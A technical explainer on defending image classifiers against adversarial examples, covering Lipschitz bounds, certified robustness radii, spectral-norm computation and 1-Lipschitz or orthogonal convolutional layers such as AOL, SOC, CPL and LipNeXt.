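# Limiting Layer Sensitivity and Smoothing Pooling Layers as Defences Against Adversarial Examples

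## What are adversarial examples, and why would limiting sensitivity stop them?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "cat" or "truck". The attacker adds a faint pattern to a picture that the classifier labels correctly. A person usually sees no difference between the two versions, but the classifier's label changes. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, categorizes this as an evasion attack, in which the attacker modifies the inputs to a model already in use but not the model itself.

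*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with limited sensitivity, traces the discovery of adversarial examples to two groups. Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker could evade support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) and neural networks by altering their inputs. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers, in work from 2013 that appeared at a conference in 2014, and coined the name "adversarial example". These alterations take little computation to find, but random noise of the same size rarely does the same damage. A classifier can therefore do well in ordinary testing and still fail when someone deliberately searches for changes that fool it.

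Many defences change a classifier's training data or screen its inputs, but two others change its architecture. One limits how much each layer can amplify a small change, and the other smooths the image's intermediate representations so that less of the change reaches later layers.

### The classifier and the size of a change

A convolutional network passes an image through a sequence of layers. Each convolutional layer slides small filters, often 3×3 grids of learned numbers, across its input. At every position it multiplies the filter by the patch underneath and adds up the products. The results form a feature map, a grid that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. A nonlinear function follows, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Many networks also contain pooling layers, which summarise each patch of a feature map in one number. The last layer produces one score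 per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is that score minus the second-highest score.

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32×32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers. Researchers scale these numbers to lie between 0 and 1, so adjacent brightness levels differ by 1/255. Two norms are common measures of a change to an image. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single difference. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make in the chosen norm. An attack succeeds if it finds a valid image within ε of the original that the classifier labels wrongly.

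Robustness percentages measured under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets are not comparable. Common budgets on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 36/255 in ℓ2, and the ℓ∞ budget allows much larger changes even though its number is smaller. It lets the attacker move all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8 brightness levels each, a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.74. The ℓ2 budget limits that length to 0.141, which is enough to move one number by 36 levels or all of them by about two thirds of a level each.

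### Attacks, and training against them

Researchers usually test defences with white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but NIST studies this case because it tests a system against the worst adversary it could meet.

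The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the loss, which measures how badly the classifier does on an image with a known label. The attacker computes how the loss responds to each pixel value and adjusts the image to raise it, much as training adjusts the network's weights to lower it. In the ℓ∞ version, each step moves every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss, then brings the image back within the budget if necessary. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

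That was somewhat optimistic about PGD as people ran it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that PGD's fixed step size and usual loss function could each make it fail, so that a weak defence looked strong. The paper's replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

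Two percentages summarise such a test. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack and budget. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-random models from papers that had proposed defences. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%.

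Adversarial training is the defence that has held up best. Mądry and colleagues defined it as finding the network weights that minimise the average loss, where the loss on each image is the highest an attacker could cause within the budget. In practice, the training procedure runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights on the altered versions. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried, which AutoAttack later reduced to 44.04%. The approach has since improved. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, an ordinarily trained network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞. In April 2026 the top entry, trained on 300 million synthetic images, had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

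However, adversarial training does not prove that a network is robust. PGD only approximates the worst case, as Brau and colleagues point out, so training minimises a loss smaller than the true worst-case loss. The resulting robust accuracy measures performance only against the attacks that people have tried. A stronger attack may still lower it, as has often happened with AutoAttack.

### The Lipschitz constant

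Limiting sensitivity is a way to get a proof. The relevant quantity is the Lipschitz constant, the most by which a function can multiply the distance between two inputs. A function f has Lipschitz constant at most L, in the ℓ2 norm, if for every pair of inputs u and v

‖f(u) − f(v)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖u − v‖₂.

If two images are 0.1 apart, their score lists are at most 0.1 apart when L = 1 and at most 10 apart when L = 100. The condition applies to the scores and cannot apply to the label, which jumps when the input crosses the boundary between two classes.

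The Lipschitz constant of a single layer is relatively easy to find. A convolution is a linear operation, apart from an added bias that cancels when we subtract one output from another. The Lipschitz constant of a linear operation is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch an input in ℓ2. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1 because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart.

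When layers follow one another, the product of their constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. Suppose one layer has constant A and the next has constant B. Two inputs at distance d leave the first layer at most A·d apart and the second at most B·A·d apart, and the same step applies to each further layer. Many networks also contain shortcuts that add a block's input to its output, and there the constants add. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the bound for such a block as 1 plus the constant of the part that the shortcut skips.

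Because the layers' constants multiply, the combined bound can grow quickly with depth. Twenty layers that each stretch distances by a factor of at most 1.5 have a combined bound of about 3,300. Most designs in this field limit every layer to 1 because that keeps the combined bound at 1. The resulting network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its scores never change by more than its input does, measured in ℓ2 distance.

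According to Brau and colleagues, Szegedy and colleagues had already treated a deep network as a series of operators, bounded how much each could amplify a change, and found the bounds to be very large. Large bounds do not prove that a network is fragile, because multiplying them together assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can, which is usually too pessimistic. But they do mean that nothing in the architecture rules fragility out.

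### From a margin to a guarantee

If we know L, we can turn a classifier's margin into a distance within which no attack can succeed. Let c be the predicted class, j any rival class, and δ the attacker's change to the image. To make the classifier choose j, the attacker must eliminate c's lead over j.

Let s be the distance, in ℓ2, by which the whole list of scores moves. For a given s, the attacker does best if all the movement goes into the two scores that matter, with c's score falling by s/√2 and j's rising by s/√2. (The squares of the two shifts add up to s², as they must.) The lead then shrinks by √2·s, and no other movement of the same length shrinks it more. But the Lipschitz condition caps s at L·‖δ‖₂. The lead therefore shrinks by at most √2·L·‖δ‖₂, and the prediction cannot change as long as

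‖δ‖₂ < margin / (√2 · L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Its denominator would contain 2L if both scores could move by the full L·‖δ‖₂ at once. The factor is √2 instead of 2 because the combined change in the scores has Euclidean length at most L·‖δ‖₂. Luo and colleagues prove the general version for other norms. In ℓ∞ the factor is 2, and L must be the constant measured in ℓ∞.

If a 1-Lipschitz network classifies an image with a margin of 0.3, its certified radius is 0.3 / 1.414 = 0.212. This exceeds the usual test radius of 36/255 = 0.141, so no attack within that budget can change the prediction, regardless of method or computing power. With the same margin, a network with L = 2 would have a certified radius of 0.106, which is too small to guarantee the prediction at 36/255. A 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of about 0.2 to reach the test radius.

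Calculating the certified radius takes only one ordinary run of the network, because the scores supply the margin and the builder of the network already knows L. Finding out for certain whether any adversarial example exists within a given distance is an NP-complete problem for ordinary ReLU networks, and in practice it takes too much computation for networks of useful size. The certified radius is only a lower bound, so the nearest adversarial example may be much further away.

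Brau and colleagues illustrate the role of L with one CIFAR-10 image and two networks. The first is a ResNet-56, a common convolutional design with 56 layers and shortcuts, trained without any limit on its sensitivity. Its margin on the image is 10.2, but this drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07. That is an average fall of about 146 per unit of distance, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 100 or so. The second network is 1-Lipschitz and has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. By the formula, its margin must be about 0.34, some thirty times smaller than the ResNet's. This is a single image, chosen to illustrate the point, but it shows why a large margin is little evidence of robustness unless L is known.

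Rescaling all the scores neither improves the guarantee nor makes the network safer, because what matters is the ratio of margin to sensitivity. Multiplying every score by 100 makes the margin and L both 100 times larger, so the radius stays the same. Dividing the ResNet-56's scores by 100 shrinks its margin from 10.2 to 0.102, but the boundary stays about 0.07 away. The highest score on every image is still the highest after rescaling, so the network's decisions don't change.

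However, rescaling a model's scores can make a careless test overstate its robustness. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 model whose scores were so large that the gradient of the usual loss rounded to zero, which left PGD with no direction to follow. The version of PGD in AutoAttack that uses this loss reduced the model's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the full ensemble reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the scores by a constant made standard PGD work again without changing any of the model's decisions.

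A useful guarantee therefore requires a network with a small, known L, and training that produces large margins under that limit. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama combined the two early on in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018). During training they add √2·ε·L to the score of every wrong class, so that an image counts as correctly classified only when its margin is large enough to certify a radius of ε. They describe the result as a compromise between an ordinary network, which is expressive but extremely non-smooth, and a constant function, which gives every image the same scores. No attack can change the output of a constant function, but it is useless as a classifier. All work on this defence has to trade expressiveness against smoothness.

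### Robust and provably robust

Certificates allow a third percentage, certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Correctness is a separate condition because a certificate only guarantees that a prediction is stable. If a network confidently classifies a cat as a truck, the certificate guarantees that it will also classify every nearby image as a truck.

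We want to know the share of images that the model classifies correctly and that no attack within the budget can break. Robust accuracy is an upper bound on this share, because an attack can miss adversarial examples, and certified accuracy is a lower bound, because a certificate can fail to cover images that are in fact robust. The two bounds are close for a small five-layer CIFAR-10 network listed on RobustBench, which was trained for provable robustness with another technique, one that tracks the range of values each unit can take. At 8/255 in ℓ∞, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64% and its certified accuracy is 32.24%, so the true share lies in between. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, against 87.14% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which has no certificate but has 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

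Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being provably robust are logically independent. Adversarial training may produce a network that is very hard to attack but that we have no practical way of proving robust. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, because a simple formula gives the distance from any input to its decision boundary, but if its margins are small, the certified radii are tiny and the proof guarantees little. A network with a Lipschitz limit and small margins has the same problem. A claim of provable robustness is therefore meaningful only if it states a radius, a norm and a percentage of images.

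### Smoothing

The argument for smoothing by pooling is more informal. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of a feature map, say 2×2 values, with its mean. If an attacker's change raises two of the four values by some amount and lowers the other two by the same amount, the mean stays the same and the change disappears. If the attacker raises all four by that amount, the mean rises by the full amount. Averaging therefore removes fine, rapidly alternating patterns and lets broad ones through, which helps to the extent that the harmful part of a change is fine-grained. An attacker who knows about the pooling layer can look for a broader pattern. Averaging is a linear operation with its own spectral norm, so smoothing also limits sensitivity, though much more to some patterns than to others.

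## How is the sensitivity of a convolutional layer measured and limited?

Bounding a network's Lipschitz constant layer by layer requires the spectral norm of each layer. In a fully connected layer, where every output depends on every input, this is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. A convolutional layer stores a set of small filters instead of this matrix, and how much it can stretch an input depends on the combined effect of the filters across the whole image.

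### One large matrix, or many small ones

A convolution is linear, so some matrix describes it. Take a row of four numbers instead of an image, and the kernel [1, −1], which subtracts from each number the one before it. The first number has nothing before it, so the layer needs a rule for the edge. Under circular padding the row wraps around, and the last number counts as the one before the first. The matrix is

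```
 1   0   0  −1
−1   1   0   0
 0  −1   1   0
 0   0  −1   1
```

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right. A real layer might have 64 input channels and 64 output channels on a 32×32 grid. It then has 65,536 inputs and 65,536 outputs, so its matrix has 4.3 billion entries, even though its 3×3 filters contain only 36,864 numbers.

The Fourier transform breaks this matrix up. It expresses any signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A circular convolution treats every position alike, so a wave that goes in comes out as a wave of the same frequency. The layer can change only the wave's height, its phase (where the peaks fall) and, with several channels, its distribution across them. Each frequency therefore has its own small matrix, with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The layer above has 1,024 frequencies and so 1,024 matrices of size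 64×64. The Fourier transform multiplies all lengths by the same constant, which means that the layer's spectral norm is the largest of the small matrices' norms:

‖W‖₂ = max over ω of ‖Ŵ(ω)‖₂,

where ω is the frequency and Ŵ(ω) is its small matrix. With one input channel and one output channel, each small matrix is a single number. The layer's singular values are then the magnitudes of the kernel's Fourier transform, a theorem that *Fast Approximate Spectral Normalization for Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses to compute norms quickly.

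We can work out [1, −1] by hand. A wave of frequency ω has the value e^(iωt) at position t, and the layer subtracts the previous value:

e^(iωt) − e^(iω(t−1)) = (1 − e^(−iω)) · e^(iωt).

The wave comes out multiplied by a fixed number, whose magnitude is the gain at that frequency:

|1 − e^(−iω)| = 2|sin(ω/2)|.

A constant signal has ω = 0 and a gain of 0, because neighbouring values don't differ. A wave that repeats every four values has a gain of 1.41. The fastest possible wave, 1, −1, 1, −1, has ω = π and comes out as 2, −2, 2, −2, a gain of 2. The spectral norm of this layer is therefore 2. An attacker can disturb the output most by adding a rapidly alternating pattern, while brightening the whole row evenly doesn't change the output.

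Miyato and colleagues (2018) flattened the filters into an ordinary matrix and used its norm in place of the layer's true norm, which gives the wrong answer for the kernel [1, −1]. The flattened matrix is a single row with norm 1.41, and dividing the kernel by that norm would leave a layer with a gain of 1.41, not 1. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, point out that the true norm is at most a fixed multiple of the flattened one, because each input value falls under several positions of the sliding filter (two in this example). Multiplying the flattened norm by this factor gives a safe bound, but often a loose one. For example, the kernel [1, 0] copies its input and has a true norm of 1, but its bound is 1.41.

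Most convolutional networks pad the edges with zeros instead of wrapping around, so Fourier analysis no longer gives the exact norm, but it still gives an upper bound. Zero-padded convolution is equivalent to placing the image on a larger canvas of zeros, convolving circularly there and cropping the result. Adding zeros doesn't change an input's length, and cropping cannot increase it. The zero-padded norm is therefore at most the highest gain over all frequencies, including those between the ones that fit the image exactly. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) explains that circular convolution takes evenly spaced samples from this continuous curve, which can miss the peak. For example, the filter [1, −1] has its highest gain, 2, on a wave that changes sign at every step. That wave doesn't fit on a ring of five numbers, where the largest gain is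 1.90. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, correct for this by multiplying the circular bound by a factor that approaches 1 as the image grows relative to the filter.

### Estimates from below, bounds from above

Computing all the singular values of every small matrix is too slow to repeat throughout training. In *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) timed this exact calculation at 725 seconds for a ResNet-152 and their method at 0.26 seconds.

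Power iteration is the classic fast method for estimating a matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the matrix and then by the matrix's transpose, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns the vector closer to the direction that the matrix stretches most. The estimate is the factor by which the matrix stretches the current vector, so it approaches the spectral norm from below.

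The estimate converges faster when the gap between the two largest singular values is wider. For example, if a matrix has singular values 1 and 0.9 and the starting vector is an even mix of the two corresponding directions, the first estimate is 0.951. It rises to 0.990 after five rounds and 0.999 after ten.

Gram iteration approaches from above. It begins with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it can never be less than the largest of them. Each round replaces the matrix G by its Gram matrix GᵀG, which squares all the singular values. After enough squarings the largest one dwarfs the others, and undoing the squarings with a root gives the bound

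(σ₁^p + σ₂^p + …)^(1/p),

where p starts at 2 and doubles each round. For the matrix with singular values 1 and 0.9, the bound starts at 1.345, and the next four rounds give 1.134, 1.046, 1.011 and 1.001. We can stop at any point and still have a valid upper bound.

Delattre and colleagues compared power iteration and Gram iteration on 100 random matrices of size 2000×1000. Power iteration took more than 2,000 rounds to converge fully, and up to 5,000 in some runs, while Gram iteration always took fewer than 15. Each Gram round takes more computation because it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector, but the method was still faster for the same precision.

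Small errors in the layer bounds matter because the network's bound is their product. For the ResNet-152, the product of the Gram bounds was 1.92 times a reference value from power iteration with zero padding. The exact circular calculation gave the same 1.92, so the excess came from the padding assumption and not from Gram iteration. Another group's upper bound, which takes less computation, overshot the reference by a factor of about 10⁹⁶. Underestimates are smaller but more dangerous, because they make every certified radius too large. In one layer of a ResNet-18, a method that relies on power iteration gave 2.03 where the reference was 2.05.

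### Why a norm of 1 is not enough

Dividing a layer's weights by its norm makes the layer 1-Lipschitz. For example, the kernel [1, −1] becomes [0.5, −0.5], with a gain of |sin(ω/2)|. But this kernel now shrinks every wave except the highest-frequency one.

In a deep network this shrinkage accumulates. Training passes the gradient backwards from the loss through each layer to compute the weight updates. A 1-Lipschitz layer cannot lengthen the gradient and usually shortens it, which Li and colleagues call gradient norm attenuation. If each of 20 layers passes on 90% of the length, only 12% remains at the input, so the early layers receive a weak training signal. The trained network is also much less sensitive to its input than the 1-Lipschitz limit permits, which keeps its margins small. The layer norms can only prove a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the certified radius in this example is about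 eight times smaller than the network's actual sensitivity would justify.

ReLU makes this worse, even though its Lipschitz constant is 1. It turns (3, −4), a vector of length 5, into (3, 0), which has length 3. In the backward pass, it sets the gradient to zero for every negative unit. A ReLU network can avoid this shrinkage only by keeping all its units positive, but then ReLU does nothing and the network is linear.

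In *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018), Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed sorting as a replacement for ReLU. Their activation, GroupSort, divides a layer's outputs into small groups and sorts each group in descending order. With groups of two, (3, −4, 1, 2) becomes (3, −4, 2, 1). This version is called MaxMin or MinMax because each pair becomes its maximum and minimum. Sorting only reorders numbers, so it preserves the length of the gradient, but it is still nonlinear because the order depends on the input. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) notes that GroupSort can also reproduce ReLU. Sorting the pair (x, 0) gives ReLU(x) first and the negative part second, so the part that ReLU would discard is kept in another channel.

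The linear layers need the same property. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. Such a matrix preserves the length of every vector, and all its singular values equal 1. A convolution is orthogonal if the small matrix at every frequency is orthogonal.

With a single channel, almost no kernels preserve lengths. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, state that under circular padding the only ones that do have a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. A short argument shows this when the kernel is small relative to the image. For the gain to be 1 at every frequency, the entry-by-entry products of the kernel and any shifted copy of itself must sum to zero. If the kernel has more than one non-zero entry, some shift makes only the last non-zero entry of one overlap the first non-zero entry of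 the other. The sum is then a product of two non-zero numbers, which cannot be zero. The theorem in *LipNeXt* makes no exception for kernels as wide as the image, but some of these also preserve lengths, such as [2/3, 2/3, −1/3] on a ring of three numbers.

Several channels leave more room. Let a layer have input channels a and b and compute, at each position t,

(a_t + b_{t−1}) / √2 and (a_t − b_{t−1}) / √2.

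This layer is orthogonal. If a and b carry the same signal, the second output is our difference filter, up to scale, and the first is the matching sum. An orthogonal layer can therefore detect edges as long as another channel keeps the information the edge detector discards.

### A penalty in the loss

Brau and colleagues divide the methods for limiting a layer's norm into three groups, according to whether the limit sits in the loss, in the layer or in the optimiser. Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, put it in the loss. They add a term for each weight matrix,

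(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm and β sets the strength. The term is zero only if W is orthogonal. With suitable step sizes, one step of gradient descent on the penalty changes each singular value σ into σ(3 − σ²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 moves to 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. This is the same as a known algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix, by Björck and Bowie.

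During training, however, the classification loss pushes the weights away from orthogonality, and there is time for only a few orthogonalization steps after each update. The weights end up close to orthogonal, but this gives no strict bound on the layer's sensitivity, so a robustness certificate would need a separate measurement of each layer after training.

A penalty can also act on the spectral norm alone. Delattre and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that applies only when a convolution's norm exceeds a target of 1. When they computed the norms with Gram iteration, all the convolutions ended at the target. Using a looser upper bound pushed some layers well below it, and using a method based on power iteration let some reach 1.1.

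Another way to limit sensitivity is to make the limit part of the classification task. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* did this by raising the scores of the wrong classes in proportion to L. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) builds on a successor called GloRo, which adds an artificial class whose score is the highest any rival class could reach within the radius ε. If the artificial class scores highest, the prediction has no certificate. Since its score rises with the layers' norms, ordinary training pushes the norms down.

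This requires a fast and tight bound for every block, which is hard to get for blocks with shortcuts. The usual bound for a block x + g(x) is 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of g, which is exact only if x and g(x) can point in the same direction where g stretches its input the most. Hu, Zou and colleagues therefore put a single convolution on the branch that the shortcut skips and place the nonlinear functions between the blocks. The block x + Conv(x) is then itself one convolution, with 1 added to the centre of the kernel, and power iteration can estimate its norm directly. For example, if Conv has the kernel [−0.5, 0.5], with norm 1, the usual bound for the block is 2, but the block's actual kernel is [0.5, 0.5], which averages neighbouring values and has norm 1.

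### Layers that are 1-Lipschitz for every parameter value

Most research uses a different approach, in which the layer applies a fixed formula to its free parameters θ before using them. The formula makes the layer 1-Lipschitz for any θ, so ordinary gradient descent can update θ without constraint.

**Spectral normalisation** uses the simplest formula, W = θ / ‖θ‖₂. It fixes the largest singular value at 1 but may leave the rest near 0, which is the drawback we saw with [0.5, −0.5]. If we compute the norm by power iteration, the bound is only approximate.

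**AOL**, short for almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layers, rescales each column of the matrix separately. Prach and Lampert proved in 2022 that θD has a spectral norm of at most 1 if D is diagonal with

D_ii = (Σ_j |θᵀθ|_ij)^(−1/2).

The sum measures how much column i overlaps with all the columns, including itself. Perpendicular columns of length 1 need no rescaling. Two identical columns of length 1 each shrink by a factor of 1.41, and the norm of the pair drops from 1.41 to 1. The formula ignores the signs of the overlaps, so it can shrink the columns more than necessary. For example, three unit columns at 120° to one another in a plane have a norm of 1.22, and AOL reduces it to 0.87. Delattre and colleagues (2024) addressed this by computing the overlaps from a later round of Gram iteration. One more round gives a norm of 0.93 in this example, and further rounds bring it closer to 1. In the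 limit their method becomes spectral normalisation, so the number of rounds sets a compromise between AOL and spectral normalisation.

**BCOP** (block convolution orthogonal parameterisation), from Li and colleagues, builds exactly orthogonal kernels from simple steps. Each step uses a projector P, a matrix that keeps one part of a vector and removes the rest, while I − P keeps what P removes. The kernel [P, I − P] leaves one part of the channels in place and shifts the other by one position. Both parts are kept, so lengths stay the same. A k×k kernel consists of one orthogonal matrix followed by k − 1 such steps along each of the image's height and width.

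The set of orthogonal convolutions is not connected, which complicates training. Each step moves a whole number of channels, and gradient descent cannot get from one whole number to another because it changes weights a little at a time. Li and colleagues proved that 2×2 orthogonal convolutions with n channels fall into at least 2(n + 1)² separate pieces, or 8,450 for 64 channels. They therefore double the number of channels and always move half of them. A single piece can then represent every convolution that the construction could have produced with the original number of channels, but this requires four times as many parameters.

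**SOC** (skew orthogonal convolution), by Singla and Feizi, uses the matrix exponential. Let A = θ − θᵀ, so that Aᵀ = −A. Then

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

is orthogonal, for much the same reason that e^(ia) has magnitude 1 for any real number a. For a convolution, each power of A means applying the same filter once more. The layer sums the first 5 terms in training and 12 in use, so it is orthogonal only up to a small error.

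**Cayley** layers, by Trockman and Kolter, use the formula (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ with the same kind of A, and **LOT** (layer-wise orthogonal training) uses θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2). Both apply their formula to the small matrix at each frequency. Because the resulting kernel is as large as the image, these layers transform the image into frequencies, multiply there and transform back instead of convolving with the kernel, both during and after training.

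**CPL**, the convex potential layer of Meunier and colleagues, includes a shortcut and its own nonlinearity σ, usually ReLU:

f(x) = x − (2 / ‖W‖₂²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

The subtracted term is a step of gradient descent on a convex function, one that curves upwards like a bowl. If the step is short enough, it never moves two points further apart, and 2/‖W‖₂² is the longest step for which this holds. The shortcut also removes the waste that ReLU causes in a plain layer. With a single number, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere. If W is the difference filter [−1, 1] acting on a pair of numbers, the layer outputs their maximum and minimum, as MaxMin does. One such step may not be able to sort larger groups. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) gives groups of three as an example, since the reordering they require need not be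 symmetric.

**SLL**, by Araujo and colleagues, is the same idea with AOL's rescaling in place of the spectral norm:

f(x) = x − 2W·D²·σ(Wᵀx + b),

with a learnable positive weight for each channel inside D. It needs no power iteration.

### What the layers cost

*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, a 2024 computer-vision conference paper by Prach, Brau and colleagues, tested seven of these layers in the same network. The network was trained in four sizes, from 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, and every model got the same training time on one A100 graphics processor. Because the time was fixed instead of the number of passes through the data, slower layers got less training. Each layer needs computation both to process each image and to transform its weights at every training step.

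| Layer | Work on each image | Extra work on the weights in training |
|---|---|---|
| AOL | one convolution | rescaling from the columns' overlaps |
| BCOP | one convolution | repeated orthogonalisation, then assembly of the kernel |
| SOC | 5 convolutions in training, 12 in use | estimate of the norm |
| Cayley | Fourier transform and back | one matrix inversion per frequency |
| LOT | Fourier transform and back | ten iterations of a matrix root per frequency |
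| CPL | two convolutions | power iteration |
| SLL | two convolutions | rescaling as in AOL |

CPL trained slightly more slowly than a standard convolution, and SOC took about three times as long. AOL and SLL were close to the standard layer at small sizes but fell behind as the number of channels grew. Cayley, LOT and BCOP were much slower. Memory use followed a similar pattern. On a 32×32 grid with 256 channels, Cayley and LOT work with a 256×256 matrix for each of 1,024 frequencies (real-valued images make about half of them redundant), while a 3×3 convolution has nine such matrices. The largest LOT model did not fit into 80 gigabytes of memory. After training, AOL and BCOP ran as fast as ordinary convolutions because the finished kernel can be stored.

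Prach and colleagues recommended CPL overall, SOC when computing power is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when inference speed matters most. They looked for vanishing gradients in the layers that can shrink their input (AOL, CPL and SLL) and found no evidence of them. Layers with a built-in shortcut generally did best, whether or not they were orthogonal. These results seem to count against the gradient attenuation argument for orthogonal layers. But Hu and colleagues report that AOL, CPL and SLL layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training. The argument may therefore be right that layers in a good network end up nearly orthogonal, but wrong that they must all be orthogonal from the start.

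Those timings are for the software and designs of 2024, when many of the layers supported only plain 3×3 convolutions. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library, adds orthogonal versions of the strided, grouped and dilated convolutions that modern networks use. Strided convolutions skip positions, grouped ones process sets of channels separately, and dilated ones leave gaps between the filter's entries. The library constructs explicit kernels, so these layers avoid converting to frequencies and back.

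### An optimiser that stays on the orthogonal matrices

At each step, training has to evaluate every formula above and compute gradients through it. LipNeXt needs no such formula because its weight matrices start out orthogonal and its optimiser keeps them orthogonal at every update.

An ordinary training step would not do that. Picture an orthogonal matrix as an arrow of length 1 that can turn but not grow. Pushing the tip sideways by 0.1 gives an arrow of length 1.005, and many such pushes add up. The optimiser instead takes the gradient ∇ at the current matrix X and removes the part that would stretch X:

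g = ∇ − X · ½(Xᵀ∇ + ∇ᵀX).

It then turns X instead of pushing it:

X_new = X · exp(−η Xᵀg),

where η is the step size. The matrix Xᵀg has the same property as A in SOC, so its exponential is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices.

Computing a matrix exponential normally takes many operations. Hu and colleagues observe that large networks train with small steps, around 0.001, and that the first few terms of the series are enough to approximate the exponential of a nearly zero matrix. They use terms up to the second, third or fourth power, depending on the size of the update, and compute the full exponential only for large updates. This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. SOC cannot use this shortcut because it takes the exponential of the whole parameter matrix rather than a small change to it. The approximation errors accumulate, so the optimiser replaces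 each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the data.

They also adapt Lookahead, a technique that regularly averages the current weights with those from some steps earlier. The average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal, so the optimiser instead returns to the earlier matrix and applies half of the total rotation made since then.

No one has yet found an optimiser of this kind for convolutional kernels, according to Brau and colleagues. Attention, the mechanism with which transformer networks combine information from different positions, is no substitute, since it multiplies the input by itself and has no finite Lipschitz constant. LipNeXt instead moves information between positions by shifting channels, which is the one thing a length-preserving single-channel filter can do. Its basic block computes

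Z = σ(M · Rᵀ · S(R(X + p)) + b).

R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix channels. S shifts a sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of the four directions, wrapping at the edges, and leaves the other three quarters in place. Rotating with R, shifting some channels and rotating back is much the same as a BCOP step, except that the block never assembles a kernel. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 85.0% to 62.2% without the shifts, and to 79.0% with all channels shifted. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel destroys positional information. The term p, a learned value for each position, supplies some of that information. Adding p doesn't change the distances between images, because every image gets the same values.

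The activation σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Like sorting, this preserves the length of the gradient. Taking the absolute value of only half of the channels is equivalent to MaxMin with a rotation before and after it, since max(x, y) = (x + y + |x − y|)/2.

With this design, Hu and colleagues trained networks of one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. On eight H100 processors, the one-billion-parameter model took 8.9 minutes per pass through the data. BRONet, a 2025 network with 86 million parameters that works in frequencies as Cayley does, took 10.5 minutes. LipNeXt is faster partly because it trains stably in a 16-bit format, while BRONet needs complex numbers. The network with linear residual blocks sometimes overflowed in the 16-bit format and needed 32 bits. But low precision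 makes orthogonality less exact, and Brau and colleagues caution that the validity of the Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic used throughout training.

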